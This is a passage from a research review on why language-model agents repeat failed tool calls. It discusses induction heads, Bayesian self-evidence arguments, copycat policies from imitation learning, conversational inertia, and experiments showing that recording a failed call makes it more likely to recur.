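Wang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Induction Head Toxicity Mechanistically Explains Repetition Curse in Large Language Models*, argue that runaway repetition happens when induction heads crowd out the rest of the network. To measure a head's importance $I_h$, they replace the token to be copied with a random one, restore that head's original output, and see how much of the lost logit comes back. Their toxicity ratio is the induction heads' share of the total importance at step $t$:

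$$\tau_t = \frac{\sum_{h \in \text{induction}} |I_h^{(t)}|}{\sum_{\text{all } h} |I_h^{(t)}|}$$

One paper counts the top 2% of heads as induction heads and calls the model's state toxic when the ratio reaches 0.65. A repeated token then makes the next prediction more certain, which favors the induction heads further.

In the experiments, five models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters had to repeat a token between 2 and 512 times. They usually wrote too many copies, and overshot by much more when the requested number was large. As a remedy, Wang and colleagues scale down the induction heads' contribution by a logarithmic factor, a method they call descaling. Descaling raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, only from 2.21 to 2.25, while halving the contribution raised it to 2.31.

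This is weak support for a theory of unwanted loops. The models had been told to repeat, so copying heads dominated as expected, and the failure was that the models did not stop. The proof that toxicity persists once it begins is informal and assumes that dominant induction heads reinforce themselves. Perplexity also does not show whether a descaled model can still learn from examples, which is the ability most at risk. The paper gives the best scaling factor as 2 in one place and 10 in another, and its withdrawal in December 2025 is one more reason not to rely on its numbers. Doan's experiments give better support for the narrower claim that induction heads contribute to loops.

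### Two routes into the same loop

In their comparison of spontaneous loops with loops already present in the prompt, Mahaut and Franzon also estimated whether each attention head in Pythia-1.4B favored the next token of the loop or the likeliest alternative. Two heads favored the loop in both conditions, but in spontaneous loops they became strongly active only at the second cycle. They suggest that a model may start looping for some other reason and that the first few repetitions then activate the copying heads, as a loop in the prompt does.

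In prompted loops, the attention heads that favored leaving the loop grew stronger and more numerous with each cycle. They may be doing something like copy suppression, but their role is still uncertain.

The two kinds of loop also responded differently to random sampling. When the prompt contained several copies, the model kept reproducing almost the same text even when sampling from nearly the whole probability distribution. Spontaneous loops mostly continued too, but the repeated text changed. If agents behave the same way, more random sampling might vary the calls of an agent that loops spontaneously, but have less effect on one that is copying a call it has already made several times.

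An agent with a repeated call in its transcript resembles the prompted condition more closely, because the exact string is there to copy. The first repeat fits less well, because the transcript before it contains only one copy of the call, followed by a result and often by other steps. Mahaut and Franzon treated a single copy of the text as a baseline that was not enough to start a loop. It seems plausible that many loops begin when the agent re-derives the same call, and that copying takes over once the transcript contains two or three identical calls. In that case, the same loop would have different causes at different points, and researchers who measured only the fifth repeat would learn little about how it began.

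### From small models to agents

These experiments used random tokens, letter puzzles, short passages and ordinary prose rather than agent transcripts, mostly in models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. The evidence is also weaker for larger models. Olsson and colleagues rate their evidence that induction heads contribute to learning from context as strong and causal for small models, but only medium for large ones, where they ran no ablations and relied mainly on correlations. *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* notes that research on the mechanisms of looping has concentrated on text models and covers reasoning models, which now power many agents, much less.

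There are still good reasons to expect the circuit to matter in agents. Induction heads appeared in every model with more than one layer that Olsson and colleagues trained, and tool calls are rigid strings with long shared openings, which suits prefix matching well. It is unclear how much these heads add to everything else that affects the choice of a call. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, uses induction heads as a case study in three chapters and warns that the gap between what models can do and what researchers understand about them may widen as models grow.

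Crosbie and Shutova's blocking method could settle whether induction heads promote repeated calls in an open model. A researcher would take a transcript in which an agent is about to repeat a failed call and block attention from the new call to the old one, only in the heads with high prefix-matching scores. If this lowered the log-probability of the repeat much more than the same block in random heads did, it would show that the circuit was promoting the repeat. If the log-probability barely changed, the model was probably re-deriving the call or copying it in another way. Measuring the log-probability of the call's first token separately would also show whether induction heads influence the decision to repeat the call or mainly complete a call that the model has already begun to write.

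## Why an agent's past turns act as examples to imitate

Induction heads explain how a network can copy an old tool call, but not why training would produce a model that continues its own past behavior. Part of the reason is that people are consistent. Someone who has run the same failing command three times is more likely than most people to run it a fourth time, so a model that predicts human text well should assign a higher probability to a fourth run after seeing the first three. When the model acts as an agent, it makes the same kind of prediction from commands it wrote itself.

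### Past actions as evidence about the author

Suppose the training text includes terminal logs by two kinds of author. After a command fails, a persistent author runs it again with probability 0.9, and an adaptive author does so with probability 0.2. One author in ten is persistent. A model that starts reading a new log can't tell which kind of author wrote it, so at the first failure it should predict a repeat with probability

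$$0.1 \times 0.9 + 0.9 \times 0.2 = 0.27$$

A persistent author is 4.5 times as likely to repeat an action as an adaptive author is, so each repeat multiplies the odds that the author is persistent by 4.5. Those odds start at 1 to 9 and rise to 1 to 2 after the first repeat.

| Repeats so far | Probability that the author is persistent | Predicted chance of another repeat |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.27 |
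| 1 | 0.33 | 0.43 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| 3 | 0.91 | 0.84 |

The predicted chance of a repeat rises because each repeat makes it more probable that the more repetitive author is writing, while both authors' habits stay the same. It levels off near 0.9, much like the probabilities in Xu's experiments with repeated sentences. A different command after three repeats would be evidence for the other author, and the predicted chance of a repeat at the next failure would drop from 0.84 to 0.59.

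A model that infers from the earlier turns that their author is persistent should predict persistence in general, not just the particular tokens an induction head would promote. An agent that has repeated a failed search might then be more likely to repeat a failed test run.

The predictions in the table are correct for a log that someone else wrote. If a harness samples an agent's actions from them, the first repeat happens by chance, with probability 0.27. That repeat then counts as evidence of a persistent author, which makes the model more likely to produce another. Four repeats in a row have a probability of 6.7%, compared with 0.5% if the chance had stayed at 0.27 each time. Under greedy decoding, two repeats make a third certain, because no other command can have a probability above 0.32.

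An ideal predictor would behave this way, but that does not establish that language models do anything like this calculation. The premise is still plausible. Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) point out in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* that a model trained on the behavior of many agents correctly learns to use an agent's actions as evidence about which agent is acting.

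### Observing an action and choosing one

The agent's mistake is to treat its own choice as an observation. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) illustrates this with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model trained on records of the expert's choices and their results, but not of what the expert knew, correctly learns that the box the expert opens always contains the prize. When the model has to choose, it picks a box at random and then, by the same rule, predicts a prize with certainty, although the true chance is one half.

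Let $\theta$ be what the expert knew, $a$ the action and $o$ the result. If the expert acted, both the choice and the result are evidence about $\theta$:

$$P(\theta \mid a, o) \propto P(\theta)\,P(a \mid \theta)\,P(o \mid \theta, a)$$

If the model acted, without knowing $\theta$, only the result is evidence:

$$P(\theta \mid \mathrm{do}(a), o) \propto P(\theta)\,P(o \mid \theta, a)$$

The notation $\mathrm{do}(a)$ comes from the theory of causality and marks an intervention, which is an action not produced by its usual causes. The factor $P(a \mid \theta)$ disappears because the model's choice did not depend on $\theta$. In the example with two kinds of author, $\theta$ is the kind of author. Without $P(a \mid \theta)$, the predicted chance of a repeat stays at 0.27 no matter how many repeats the transcript contains.

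Ortega and colleagues also show how the error can outweigh bad results. Their second example is a gambling machine with five arms. The best arm pays out with probability 0.75, and each of the others with probability 0.25. An expert knows which arm is best but pulls it with probability 0.6, and each of the others with probability 0.1. A model that doesn't know the best arm imitates this expert for 20 rounds.

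Suppose the model pulls arm 3 and gets nothing. An empty result is three times as likely if another arm is best, so the odds that arm 3 is best, relative to any other arm, should fall to a third of what they were. But if the model treats its own pull as the expert's, the choice of arm is also evidence, because the expert is six times as likely to pull arm 3 if it is best. Together the two factors double the odds, so each failed pull makes the model more confident that arm 3 is best.

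In one of three such runs, the model pulled arm 3 in 19 of the 20 rounds, although that arm gave a reward only five times and arm 1 was the best. In the second run it settled on another wrong arm, and in the third it found the right one. When the model treated its past actions as interventions, it pulled arm 1 at least eight times in the last ten rounds of all three runs. Three runs of each kind are only an illustration, but the arithmetic doesn't depend on them.

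The argument carries over to agents because human text leaves out much of what its writers knew. A person who reruns a failed download may have just reconnected to the network, but the log will show the retry and not the reconnection. A model trained on such logs learns that people often have a reason for retrying. When the agent then retries without anyone having fixed the connection, the retry in its transcript still looks as if it had a reason.

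Ortega and colleagues note that this error becomes negligible when observations reveal enough about the hidden information. In the gambling example, if an empty result were ten times, rather than three times, as likely from a wrong arm as from the best one, a failed pull would lower the odds that the arm is the best to 0.6 of their previous value. So an error message that includes the reason a command cannot work should discourage a repeat more reliably than an empty reply.

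A larger model or more data of the same kind does not remove the error, since the model's predictions about the experts are already right. Douglas and colleagues show that training on the model's own actions can reduce it. They built a padlock game with 15 switches, where the correct setting was always the same for the first ten and random for the last five. Only the experts knew the random settings. A small model trained on expert games learned that the lock opens once the player has set the last switches, so it predicted that the lock would open after its own guesses too. The KL divergence between its predicted chance of success and the true one (zero when the two are equal) was 1.39. It fell to 0.18 after further training on the model's own games, with the failures marked.

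Developers now train agents extensively on their own actions, and this later training can weaken the tendency to imitate past turns that comes from pure prediction. We can't infer from a toy padlock example how much of that tendency remains in a current coding agent.

### Copycat policies in driving and robotics

Engineers who train robots and cars from recordings met a related problem earlier. In imitation learning, a network called a policy learns to predict an expert's action from what the expert saw. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a car with a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. If the policy's input includes the dashboard, it can predict braking in the recordings very well from the light. On the road, the policy brakes only if the light is already on, but the light comes on only when the car brakes, so the car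 never starts braking.

To test this, they added the expert's previous action to the policy's input in a set of standard control tasks and video games. All the policies predicted held-out recordings almost perfectly, but those that saw the previous action needed far more recordings to perform as well as those that didn't, or never did. In *Pong*, the policy that saw the previous action predicted the expert better but played worse. Similarly, in an earlier driving experiment that they cite, a policy that saw the car's past positions predicted the recordings better than one that didn't, but it drove only about half as far and had almost twice as many collisions.

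Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020) named the most common form of this the copycat problem in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*. Their example is a driver who waits at a red light and sets off when it turns green. The recording shows a run of brake actions followed by a run of throttle actions. A policy that always repeats the expert's last action gets every step right except the switch from brake to throttle, so it scores very well on the recording. When the policy drives the car itself, it never leaves the light because it keeps repeating its own braking.

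Wen and colleagues expected a policy to repeat past actions when the expert's consecutive actions are strongly correlated and the policy can infer the past actions from its input. They trained policies on six simulated robots and measured how well a separate network could predict each action from the previous nine. On all six, the policy's actions were easier to predict than the expert's, with an error about a third as large for one robot and less than a thirtieth as large for another. A simulated walker fell over because its right knee kept repeating the previous movement, and some running robots never started to move.

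In the most persuasive part of this work, Wen and colleagues trained a policy so that its internal representation held no information about the previous action beyond what it needed to predict the next one. Its actions became less predictable from past actions, and its reward rose on every robot, more than doubling for the walker. Some history still helped. On five of the six robots, even an ordinary policy did better with two frames than with one, because a single frame doesn't show how fast anything is moving.

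Ortega's gambler goes wrong because the expert knew something that the model can't see. A copycat policy can go wrong even when it can see everything it needs, such as the traffic light, because copying was an easier way to predict the recordings.

A language-model agent meets the second of Wen's conditions, since its past actions are in its context word for word. Whether it meets the first depends on its training data. Consecutive tool calls almost always have the same form, so a model should learn to copy the form. Exact repeats are probably less common, as they are among sentences in Wikipedia, so copying the whole call would predict the next one correctly less often. The parallel therefore explains why agents stick to a kind of action better than it explains why they issue the identical call.

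Robotics still has not solved this problem. According to *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026), each instance has needed its own fix, and no fix has been shown to work on other instances. Researchers also disagree about the cause. Some attribute the failures to the policy misidentifying what causes the expert's actions, and others to the policy reaching situations that the recordings don't cover.

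An experiment with navigation policies makes the second view more plausible. In *MOON* (2026), four policies followed written instructions through simulated buildings. The researchers stopped each policy when it had strayed more than two meters from its route and had just taken a step forward. The policies continued without turning in 48% of cases when they had their visual history and in 11% when they didn't. A planner that knew the shortest path continued without turning in 2%.

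The details of this result don't fit copying the last action very well, despite the resemblance. Shuffling the images in the history, or replacing them with images from another building, left the rate close to what it had been. Even a history of pure noise caused more than half the loss in success that the real one did, so the policies evidently made little use of the history's content. The researchers suspect that the presence and length of a history matter more than its content, because in training a long history always belonged to an expert who was on the right route.

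### Planting repeated actions in a prompt

Language models, at least small ones, can also be copycats in this sense. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) gave Google's Gemma 2 models a list of past button presses and their rewards, and asked which of ten buttons to press next. They generated the list at random, then added up to 100 repeats of its last action. The models had not chosen any of these actions, so the test isolates the effect of having them in the context.

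The 2-billion-parameter model chose the most frequent button 96% of the time, regardless of its reward, and became more certain as the repeats accumulated. The 27-billion-parameter model chose it 14% of the time, close to the 10% expected by chance, and became less certain as the repeats accumulated. A larger model can evidently learn not to repeat the most frequent action, at least when the rewards are listed beside the actions.

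The larger model still repeated itself, but for a different reason. It preferred whichever button had given the best rewards so far, and over 50 rounds it tried only 65% of the ten buttons on average. In the terms used for agents, it re-derived its repeats from the rewards in its record of past actions instead of copying the actions.

Schmied and colleagues attribute the frequency effect to training on prediction and compare it with the copycat problem. Results from reinforcement learning, in which the small model practiced on its own choices and learned from the rewards, support this explanation. The share of choices that went to the most frequent action fell from 70% to 35% when the list had at most ten repeats, but stayed high when it had many.

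### Attention to an agent's earlier responses

In a real agent run, the context contains the model's own past responses, each a whole response with reasoning and a command. Wan, Cao and colleagues (2026) propose in *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents* that models treat these responses like the solved examples in few-shot learning. They call the resulting tendency to imitate them conversational inertia and look for it in the model's attention.

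When they plotted attention from the current response to earlier ones, a diagonal line appeared. The tenth token of the new response gave disproportionate attention to tokens around the tenth position of each old response, the twentieth to tokens around the twentieth, and so on. To measure this, they ran the model once over the transcript, took the attention weights of the last layer and averaged them over all heads. In symbols, if $A_{i,(k,j)}$ is the averaged weight from token $i$ of the current response to token $j$ of earlier response $k$, the diagonal attention of a response with $n$ tokens is

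$$D = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\sum_{k}\;\sum_{|j-i|\le 5} A_{i,(k,j)}$$

The last sum covers the matching position and five tokens on either side. Wan and colleagues also added up the attention to all earlier responses, to the system prompt with the general instructions, and to the user messages, which in these agents contain the observations from the environment.

As runs grew longer, attention to earlier responses rose steadily, while attention to the system prompt fell. Attention to user messages, which contain the observations, stayed roughly the same. Every round adds both a response and an observation, so the growing amount of text alone doesn't explain why only attention to responses rose. If total attention to observations stays level while their number grows, the average observation receives less. An agent might well repeat itself as a result, since the observations contain the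 evidence that an action failed.

The comparison of two models supports the same conclusion. The table shows attention averaged over eight environments, and the share of steps that repeated the previous action in two of them, a maze and a crafting game.

| | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Diagonal attention | 2.05% | 1.54% |
| All attention to earlier responses | 9.01% | 7.13% |
| Repeated last action, maze | 22.2% | 17.0% |
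| Repeated last action, crafting game | 28.1% | 6.0% |

This comparison is weak evidence because the two models differ in too many ways. The measure is also imprecise, because the band around the diagonal is up to 11 tokens wide. If a response is about 50 tokens long, the band would contain about a fifth of the attention even if the model spread it evenly over the response, and the share in the table is not much higher. The diagonal lines in the plots are better evidence of alignment than the averages.

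An agent's responses usually follow a fixed format, so a model that copied only the format, and not the action, would also attend to matching positions in its earlier responses. Wan and colleagues observed this diagonal attention pattern in maze runs where the responses were diverse.

Averaging attention over heads hides what individual heads do. The average doesn't distinguish induction heads, which promote copying, from copy-suppression heads, which reduce it. Induction heads are also a small minority, so most of the average comes from heads with other functions. Wan and colleagues report a similar trend in other layers, which answers the separate concern about looking only at the last one.

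They do not claim that this evidence identifies a cause. Fine-tuning the model to prefer responses written with less history reduced diagonal attention by more than 10% and improved scores, but it may also have changed other things that matter more.

Wan and colleagues also tested imitation more directly, in a small experiment that changed an agent's history and observed its behavior. They placed the agent at a fixed position in a maze and gave it one of two invented histories of four moves. The good history was left, left, up, up, and the bad one was right, left, right, left. The agent then had 60 steps to reach the goal. They ran each condition 64 times.

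The agents with the bad history did much worse, even when the harness kept only the six latest rounds, so that the invented moves soon dropped out of the context. In that condition, the agents spent 5.1% of their steps at a position in the direction of the goal after the good history, and 1.6% after the bad one. The agents probably imitated the invented moves, and their own moves then became the bad examples for later steps.

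The good history also passed through more of the maze, so it contained more information about it. This could have helped in the first few steps, but it is a less convincing explanation for a difference that lasted long after the information was gone. Still, a better start can leave an agent in a better place. A stricter test would give both agents the same map of the maze and vary only the moves in their histories.

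### Which earlier attempts a model can use

If past turns work as examples, it should matter which of their features the model picks up. Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, looking at whole attempts instead of single turns. They used in-context reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task several times and sees its earlier attempts and their scores before each new one. Models often improve this way, and developers have assumed that the models learn from the scores.

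The researchers gave Qwen-3.5-9B ten earlier attempts and altered them in several ways. The tasks came from MBPP, a collection of short programming problems where the reward is the share of tests the program passes, and ScienceWorld, a text game about school science experiments. Higher scores are better in both columns.

| Earlier attempts in the context | MBPP | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|
| Independent attempts at the same task | 0.250 | −32.5 |
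| Attempts from a full learning run | 0.245 | −42.2 |
| The same, with the middle parts reordered | 0.243 | −38.6 |
| The same, mixed with segments from other tasks | 0.251 | −39.7 |
| The same, with a token inserted that breaks the program | 0.242 | not applicable |
| Attempts at a different task | 0.122 | −43.0 |
| Random valid actions or code | 0.102 | −68.2 |

On MBPP, the damaged attempts were as useful as the intact ones, while random code and attempts at the wrong task cut the reward by about half or more. Kwon and colleagues conclude that the model relies on an attempt's surface form and relevance to the task, not on whether its content is correct. Yan similarly found that a model learns the form of an exam answer from examples whose questions are random tokens.

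The conclusion is somewhat too strong, because the model may still use the content of a broken example. A program with its middle lines in the wrong order still contains all the right lines, and one with a stray token is almost intact, so a model could reconstruct the correct program from either. The result shows only that the model doesn't need a working example.

ScienceWorld only partly supports the claim. Random actions clearly hurt performance there, but attempts at a different task scored −43.0, almost the same as the −42.2 for real attempts from a learning run. Kwon and colleagues suggest that science tasks share many of their actions, so an attempt at the wrong task is still partly relevant. That explanation is reasonable, but MBPP remains the only clear evidence that the task has to match.

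They also measured copying, which is more directly relevant to loops. For each programming problem, they sampled 500 programs and counted how many had the same structure as one of the ten earlier attempts. Without seeing the attempts, the model re-derived one of them 16.3% of the time because it tends to write similar programs. With the attempts in its context but no scores, it reproduced one 34.3% of the time, so slightly more than half of those repeats were due to seeing the attempts.

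Putting an attempt in the context made it more likely, and bad attempts gained at least as much as good ones. When the context already held the other nine attempts, adding the lowest-scoring one raised its log-probability by 0.42 nats per token, which multiplies the probability of a typical token by about 1.5. Adding the highest-scoring one raised its log-probability by 0.16 nats per token. The model saw no scores in this test, so the worst attempt may have gained more because its program was less likely to begin with.

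Adding the scores made the model slightly less likely to reproduce the worst attempt and slightly more likely to reproduce the best. The largest change was about 14% as large as the effect of showing the worst attempt at all. The order of the attempts mattered more. When the best attempt came last in the context, the model reproduced it in 13.2% of samples, compared with 3.0% in the original order.

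A model retrying a programming problem may be right to reuse an earlier attempt, but an agent in the middle of a task usually needs a new action once the old one has returned its result. The agent's latest action is also in the last position, where copying was strongest in these experiments, at least for good attempts. When Kwon and colleagues marked all ten attempts as failures, with a score of zero, the share of programs that reproduced one of them fell only from 30.5% to about 27%.

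## Why recording a failure can make the failed action more likely

An error message contains more information than a score of zero and may include the exact reason a call failed. Recording it ought to discourage the agent from repeating the call.

Agents nevertheless seem to do worse after a failed attempt. *Why Retrying Fails* (2026) models an agent whose steps each fail with probability $\varepsilon_0$ in a fresh context and with a higher probability $\varepsilon_1$ once the context contains a failed attempt. A task of $T$ steps succeeds with probability $(1-\varepsilon)^T$, where $\varepsilon$ is the rate for that context. Gumaan reports that fitting the model to SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs for agents to fix, gives an $\varepsilon_1$ 7.1 times as high as $\varepsilon_0$. If $\varepsilon_0$ were 2%, an agent would complete a ten-step task 82% of the time in a fresh context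 and 22% of the time after a failure. But the model assumes that a failed attempt raises the failure rate, and it doesn't identify which part of the attempt is responsible. Gumaan designed *Feedback That Backfires* to identify that part.

### Corrective gain

Take a context $C$, an action $a$ that will fail there, and the error message $o_{\text{fail}}$ that comes back. The corrective gain is the fall in the action's log-probability once the transcript contains the failure:

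$$G = \ln p(a \mid C) - \ln p\big(a \mid C \oplus (a, o_{\text{fail}})\big)$$

The record makes a repeat less likely when $G$ is positive, as it should, and more likely when $G$ is negative. Gumaan calls the second case feedback inversion.

The record adds both the text of the call and the news that it failed. To separate their effects, Gumaan also measures the log-probability after a neutral reply, $o_{\text{neut}}$, which acknowledges the call without saying how it went ("Call recorded."). Adding and subtracting that log-probability splits the gain into two terms:

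$$-G = \underbrace{\ln p\big(a \mid C \oplus (a, o_{\text{neut}})\big) - \ln p(a \mid C)}_{\Delta_{\text{copy}}} + \underbrace{\ln p\big(a \mid C \oplus (a, o_{\text{fail}})\big) - \ln p\big(a \mid C \oplus (a, o_{\text{neut}})\big)}_{\Delta_{\text{sem}}}$$

The surface-form term, $\Delta_{\text{copy}}$, is the effect of having the call in the transcript. The semantic term, $\Delta_{\text{sem}}$, is the further effect of replacing the neutral reply with an error message. Suppose the call's log-probability is −10 before the attempt, −4 after a neutral reply and −5 after an error. The surface-form term is then +6 and the semantic term is −1, so even after an error the call's log-probability is 5 nats higher than before the attempt.

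### Planted failures

Gumaan built a simulated office called ToolShed, with twelve tools for files, contacts, calendars and messages. Each failing call is a correct call with one planted mistake. The mistake may be a wrong argument name, as when `find_contact(name='Dana Bergmann')` becomes `find_contact(contact_name='Dana Bergmann')`, an extra "s" on the tool's name, or a date in the wrong format. In the other environment, CodeRepair, each failing action is a whole Python function from MBPP with one edit, such as a flipped comparison, that makes it fail its tests. The Python interpreter supplies the error message.

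The six models are small, from 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters, and belong to the SmolLM2, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Llama-3.2 families. Gumaan tested only the three smallest on CodeRepair. In this test, Gumaan gave the models the text of the failed action and recorded the probability of each token, without having them generate anything.

Planting the mistakes ensures that all models are tested on the same items. If each model had been tested on its own mistakes, the larger models would have had rarer and harder ones, and a comparison by size would have mixed the effect of model size with the effect of those differences. The drawback is that the models might not have made the planted mistakes themselves.

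### How much likelier the failed call became

In ToolShed, the corrective gain was negative for all six models, and on at least 90% of items for each. It averaged −17.38 nats per call, or −1.03 nats per token. In CodeRepair it averaged −73.55 nats, but the programs are much longer, and the gain per token was again close to −1 nat.

A rise of 1.03 nats multiplies a probability by $e^{1.03} \approx 2.8$, so a token with a probability of 0.1 before the attempt would have a probability of 0.28 after it. These factors multiply over a whole call, so a rise of 17.38 nats makes the call about 35 million times more likely. An increase that large is possible only because the exact wrong call was so improbable initially. For example, a probability of one in a billion would rise to 3.5%.

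Gumaan therefore also compared the failed call with the correct call and two other wrong ones. Among these four, the failed call's share of the probability rose from 0.06 before the attempt to 0.54 after it. Greedy decoding would have produced the failed call on none of the items before the attempt and on 19% after it. The averages hide large differences between models:

| Model | Corrective gain (nats) | Surface-form term | Semantic term | Repeat probability among four calls | Greedy repeats after failure |
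|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-135M | −23.9 | 21.7 | 2.2 | 0.14 → 0.88 | 43% |
| SmolLM2-360M | −18.6 | 16.1 | 2.5 | 0.12 → 0.75 | 41% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | −13.9 | 9.9 | 4.0 | 0.01 → 0.60 | 3% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | −21.5 | 18.3 | 2.8 | 0.01 → 0.30 | 0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | −12.4 | 9.4 | 3.3 | 0.01 → 0.25 | 0% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | −13.9 | 11.7 | 2.2 | 0.05 → 0.48 | 27% |

(For Qwen3 and Llama the terms don't sum exactly, presumably because some items lack a score in some conditions.) Almost all the repeats under greedy decoding came from the SmolLM2 family. In Qwen3-0.6B and Llama-3.2-1B, the failed call's log-probability rose by many nats, but the call never became the model's top choice.

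The surface-form term accounts for 83% of the effect in ToolShed. The semantic term is small but positive for all six models, so the error message made a repeat slightly more likely than the neutral reply did. Gumaan suggests this is because explaining the mistake requires naming the tool and the argument again. In CodeRepair, an error message can make a repeat less likely, but only very slightly. For SmolLM2-360M, the error message lowered the failed program's log-probability by 0.67 nats, while the program's presence in the transcript raised it by 71 nats.

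Gumaan also replaced the error message with a message that the call had succeeded. On average, the call's log-probability was 0.8 nats higher after the failure message than after the success message. The models may still have taken the message into account, because after a success the agent has what it needed and can move on, whereas after a failure it usually needs to make a very similar call with one thing changed.

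Still, models have trouble with negation in much simpler settings. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) reports that recent open and closed models gave a negated question the same answer as the original question in 37–71% of cases. For example, a model might answer "Madrid" to "What is not the capital of Spain?". The researchers found attention heads and neurons that suppress the original answer, and the model repeats that answer when the suppression is too weak. If models process "this call failed" in a similar way, the suppression also has to overcome the model's tendency to copy the failed call, which is already in the context.

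### Changing the record

Gumaan tested SmolLM2-135M and Qwen2.5-0.5B on transcripts that recorded the same failure in different ways. The standard record raised the failed call's log-probability by about 19 nats in these models. The table shows how much each change to the record shifted the log-probability from that level.

| Change to the record | Further change (nats) |
|---|---|
| Error message cut to a category name | −0.28 |
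| Error message expanded with the tool's signature and a hint | −0.20 |
| Error message quotes the failed call | +0.71 |
| The call fails twice | +3.33 |
| The call fails three times | +4.03 |
| Failed step moved to before the successful steps | −0.88 |
| A different wrong call failed instead | −13.71 |
| A short description of the failure replaces the call | −16.37 |
| Only "attempt 1 failed" replaces the call | −18.62 |

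Rewording the error message made no measurable difference to the probability of a repeat, even when the message named the argument that the model should have used, but adding another copy of the failed call increased it. Quoting the call inside the error message doubled the probability ($e^{0.71} \approx 2.0$), though nearly all of this came from SmolLM2-135M, where the increase was 1.31 nats, compared with 0.10 in Qwen2.5-0.5B. A second failure multiplied the probability by about 28, and a third only doubled it ($e^{0.70} \approx 2.0$). The effect leveled off much as it did when Xu and colleagues repeated plain sentences, even though here an explicit error message followed every copy.

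Removing the call had by far the largest effect. With only "attempt 1 failed" in the transcript, the failed call was about as likely as before the attempt. This bare marker worked at least as well as the description, so the benefit came from removing the call's text rather than from the wording that replaced it. Across all six models, the description removed 76% of the inversion, and in CodeRepair it turned the gain positive. But deleting the attempt entirely returns the agent to its original context, where it tends to re-derive the same call.

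### Other explanations for the rise

Recording the failed call raised its log-probability much more than the correct call's, so copying did not make everything that resembles the transcript equally more likely. The correct call, which shares most of its tokens with the failed one, rose by 4.30 nats on average, but the gap between them moved 13.12 nats in the failed call's favor. In the fourfold comparison, the failed call's share also rose above 0.06, where a uniform rise would have left it.

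Any failure in the context might make any plausible mistake more likely. To test this, Gumaan recorded the failure of a different wrong call and measured how likely the original one was, now that it no longer appeared in the transcript. Most of the rise disappeared, but about 5 nats remained. The substitute was another faulty version of the same correct call, so it contained many of the same tokens, and some copying would still have occurred. A failed call to an unrelated tool would have been a better control.

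Moving the failed call from the end of the transcript to before the successful steps reduced the effect by only 0.88 nats, so recency explains little of it. Length doesn't explain the result either. Error messages are longer than the neutral reply, but when Gumaan padded the reply to the same length, the surface-form term rose from 14.50 to 16.64 nats and the semantic term fell only from 2.84 to 2.43.

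### Failures the model would have produced itself

These controls support the claim that the string itself raises the probability of a repeat, but they all use planted mistakes. Before the attempt, greedy decoding would have produced the failing call on 0% of ToolShed items, whereas in a real transcript the agent chose every failed call itself.

The results by type of error hint that the size of the inversion depends on how unlikely the failed call was beforehand. The inversion was largest for calls that tried to write to a protected file, between −30 and −52 nats depending on the model. The planted mistake there replaces the right path with `system/config.ini`, which nothing in the task suggests. The inversion was smallest where the mistake only drops the brackets around a list, between −0.7 and −19 nats. Gumaan sees no structure in these differences, and the calls' different lengths may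 explain some of them, but the probability of an unlikely string also has more room to rise.

In *Feedback That Backfires in Games* (2026), Gumaan tested this directly on eight models of up to 1.7 billion parameters, using moves in Connect Four, Othello and Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. With planted failures, the record again made the failed move more likely, by 1.38 nats per token. The effect was clear for illegal moves, but for legal moves that lost the game or made the puzzle unsolvable, it was small enough to be due to chance. Llama-3.2-1B became less likely to repeat a failed move, although it had shown the opposite effect with tool calls.

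When the failed move was one of the model's own three most likely moves, the gain became *positive*, at +1.34 nats per token. An analysis that Gumaan hadn't planned in advance explains the reversal. Once a move was in the transcript, its probability barely depended on how likely it had been before:

| Probability of the move before the attempt | Corrective gain per token | Greedy repeats, before → after |
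|---|---|---|
| Below 1% | −2.62 | 0% → 22% |
| Above 30% | +1.68 | 91% → 38% |

If one move was 2.7 times as likely per token as another before the attempt, it was only about 1.2 times as likely after each had failed. Part of this narrowing is expected, because any change to the context weakens the link between a move's probability before and after the change. But a description of the failure that left out the move preserved most of the original preference, so writing out the move has a separate effect. Greedy decoding also repeated more of the likely moves after the description (60%) than after the full record (38%).

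This changes what the original result means for agents. In August, Gumaan expected the inversion to be most dangerous when the failed action was already plausible. In games, recording the failure makes such moves less likely, but the agent still repeats them 38% of the time, mostly because it arrives again at a choice it already favored. The repeats that come from copying are the 22% of unlikely moves that the model would never have made without seeing them. Tool calls may not follow the same pattern in detail, but the ToolShed results don't contradict it, since nearly all of the ToolShed items involve unlikely actions.

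Gumaan also followed one model, OLMo 2 1B, through its training. The inversion was present after pretraining, before the model had learned to follow instructions, which fits the idea that models learn to copy by predicting text. Most of it disappeared during direct preference optimization, a stage that trains the model to prefer one response over another. Because Gumaan followed only one small model, it's unclear whether the method or the particular training data caused the drop.

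### The extrapolation to 38 billion parameters

Within the SmolLM2 family, the inversion in ToolShed shrinks as the models grow, from 23.9 nats to 18.6 to 13.9. All of the improvement comes from the surface-form term. The semantic term stays between 2.2 and 2.5 nats, so the larger models copy less but don't make better use of the error message.

A straight line fitted to all six models against the logarithm of their size rises by 9.51 nats for every tenfold increase in parameters and reaches zero at 37.6 billion parameters. Gumaan reports this figure but rejects it. Leaving out one model at a time moves the crossing to between 20 and 79 billion, and 37.6 billion is 22 times the size of the largest model measured, which has 1.7 billion parameters. The training data also matters a great deal. Qwen2.5-0.5B and Qwen3-0.6B are nearly the same size, but their gains differ by 7.6 nats.

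The results from games add another objection. If the sign of the gain depends on how likely the failed action was, the size at which the gain reaches zero would change with the choice of planted mistakes.

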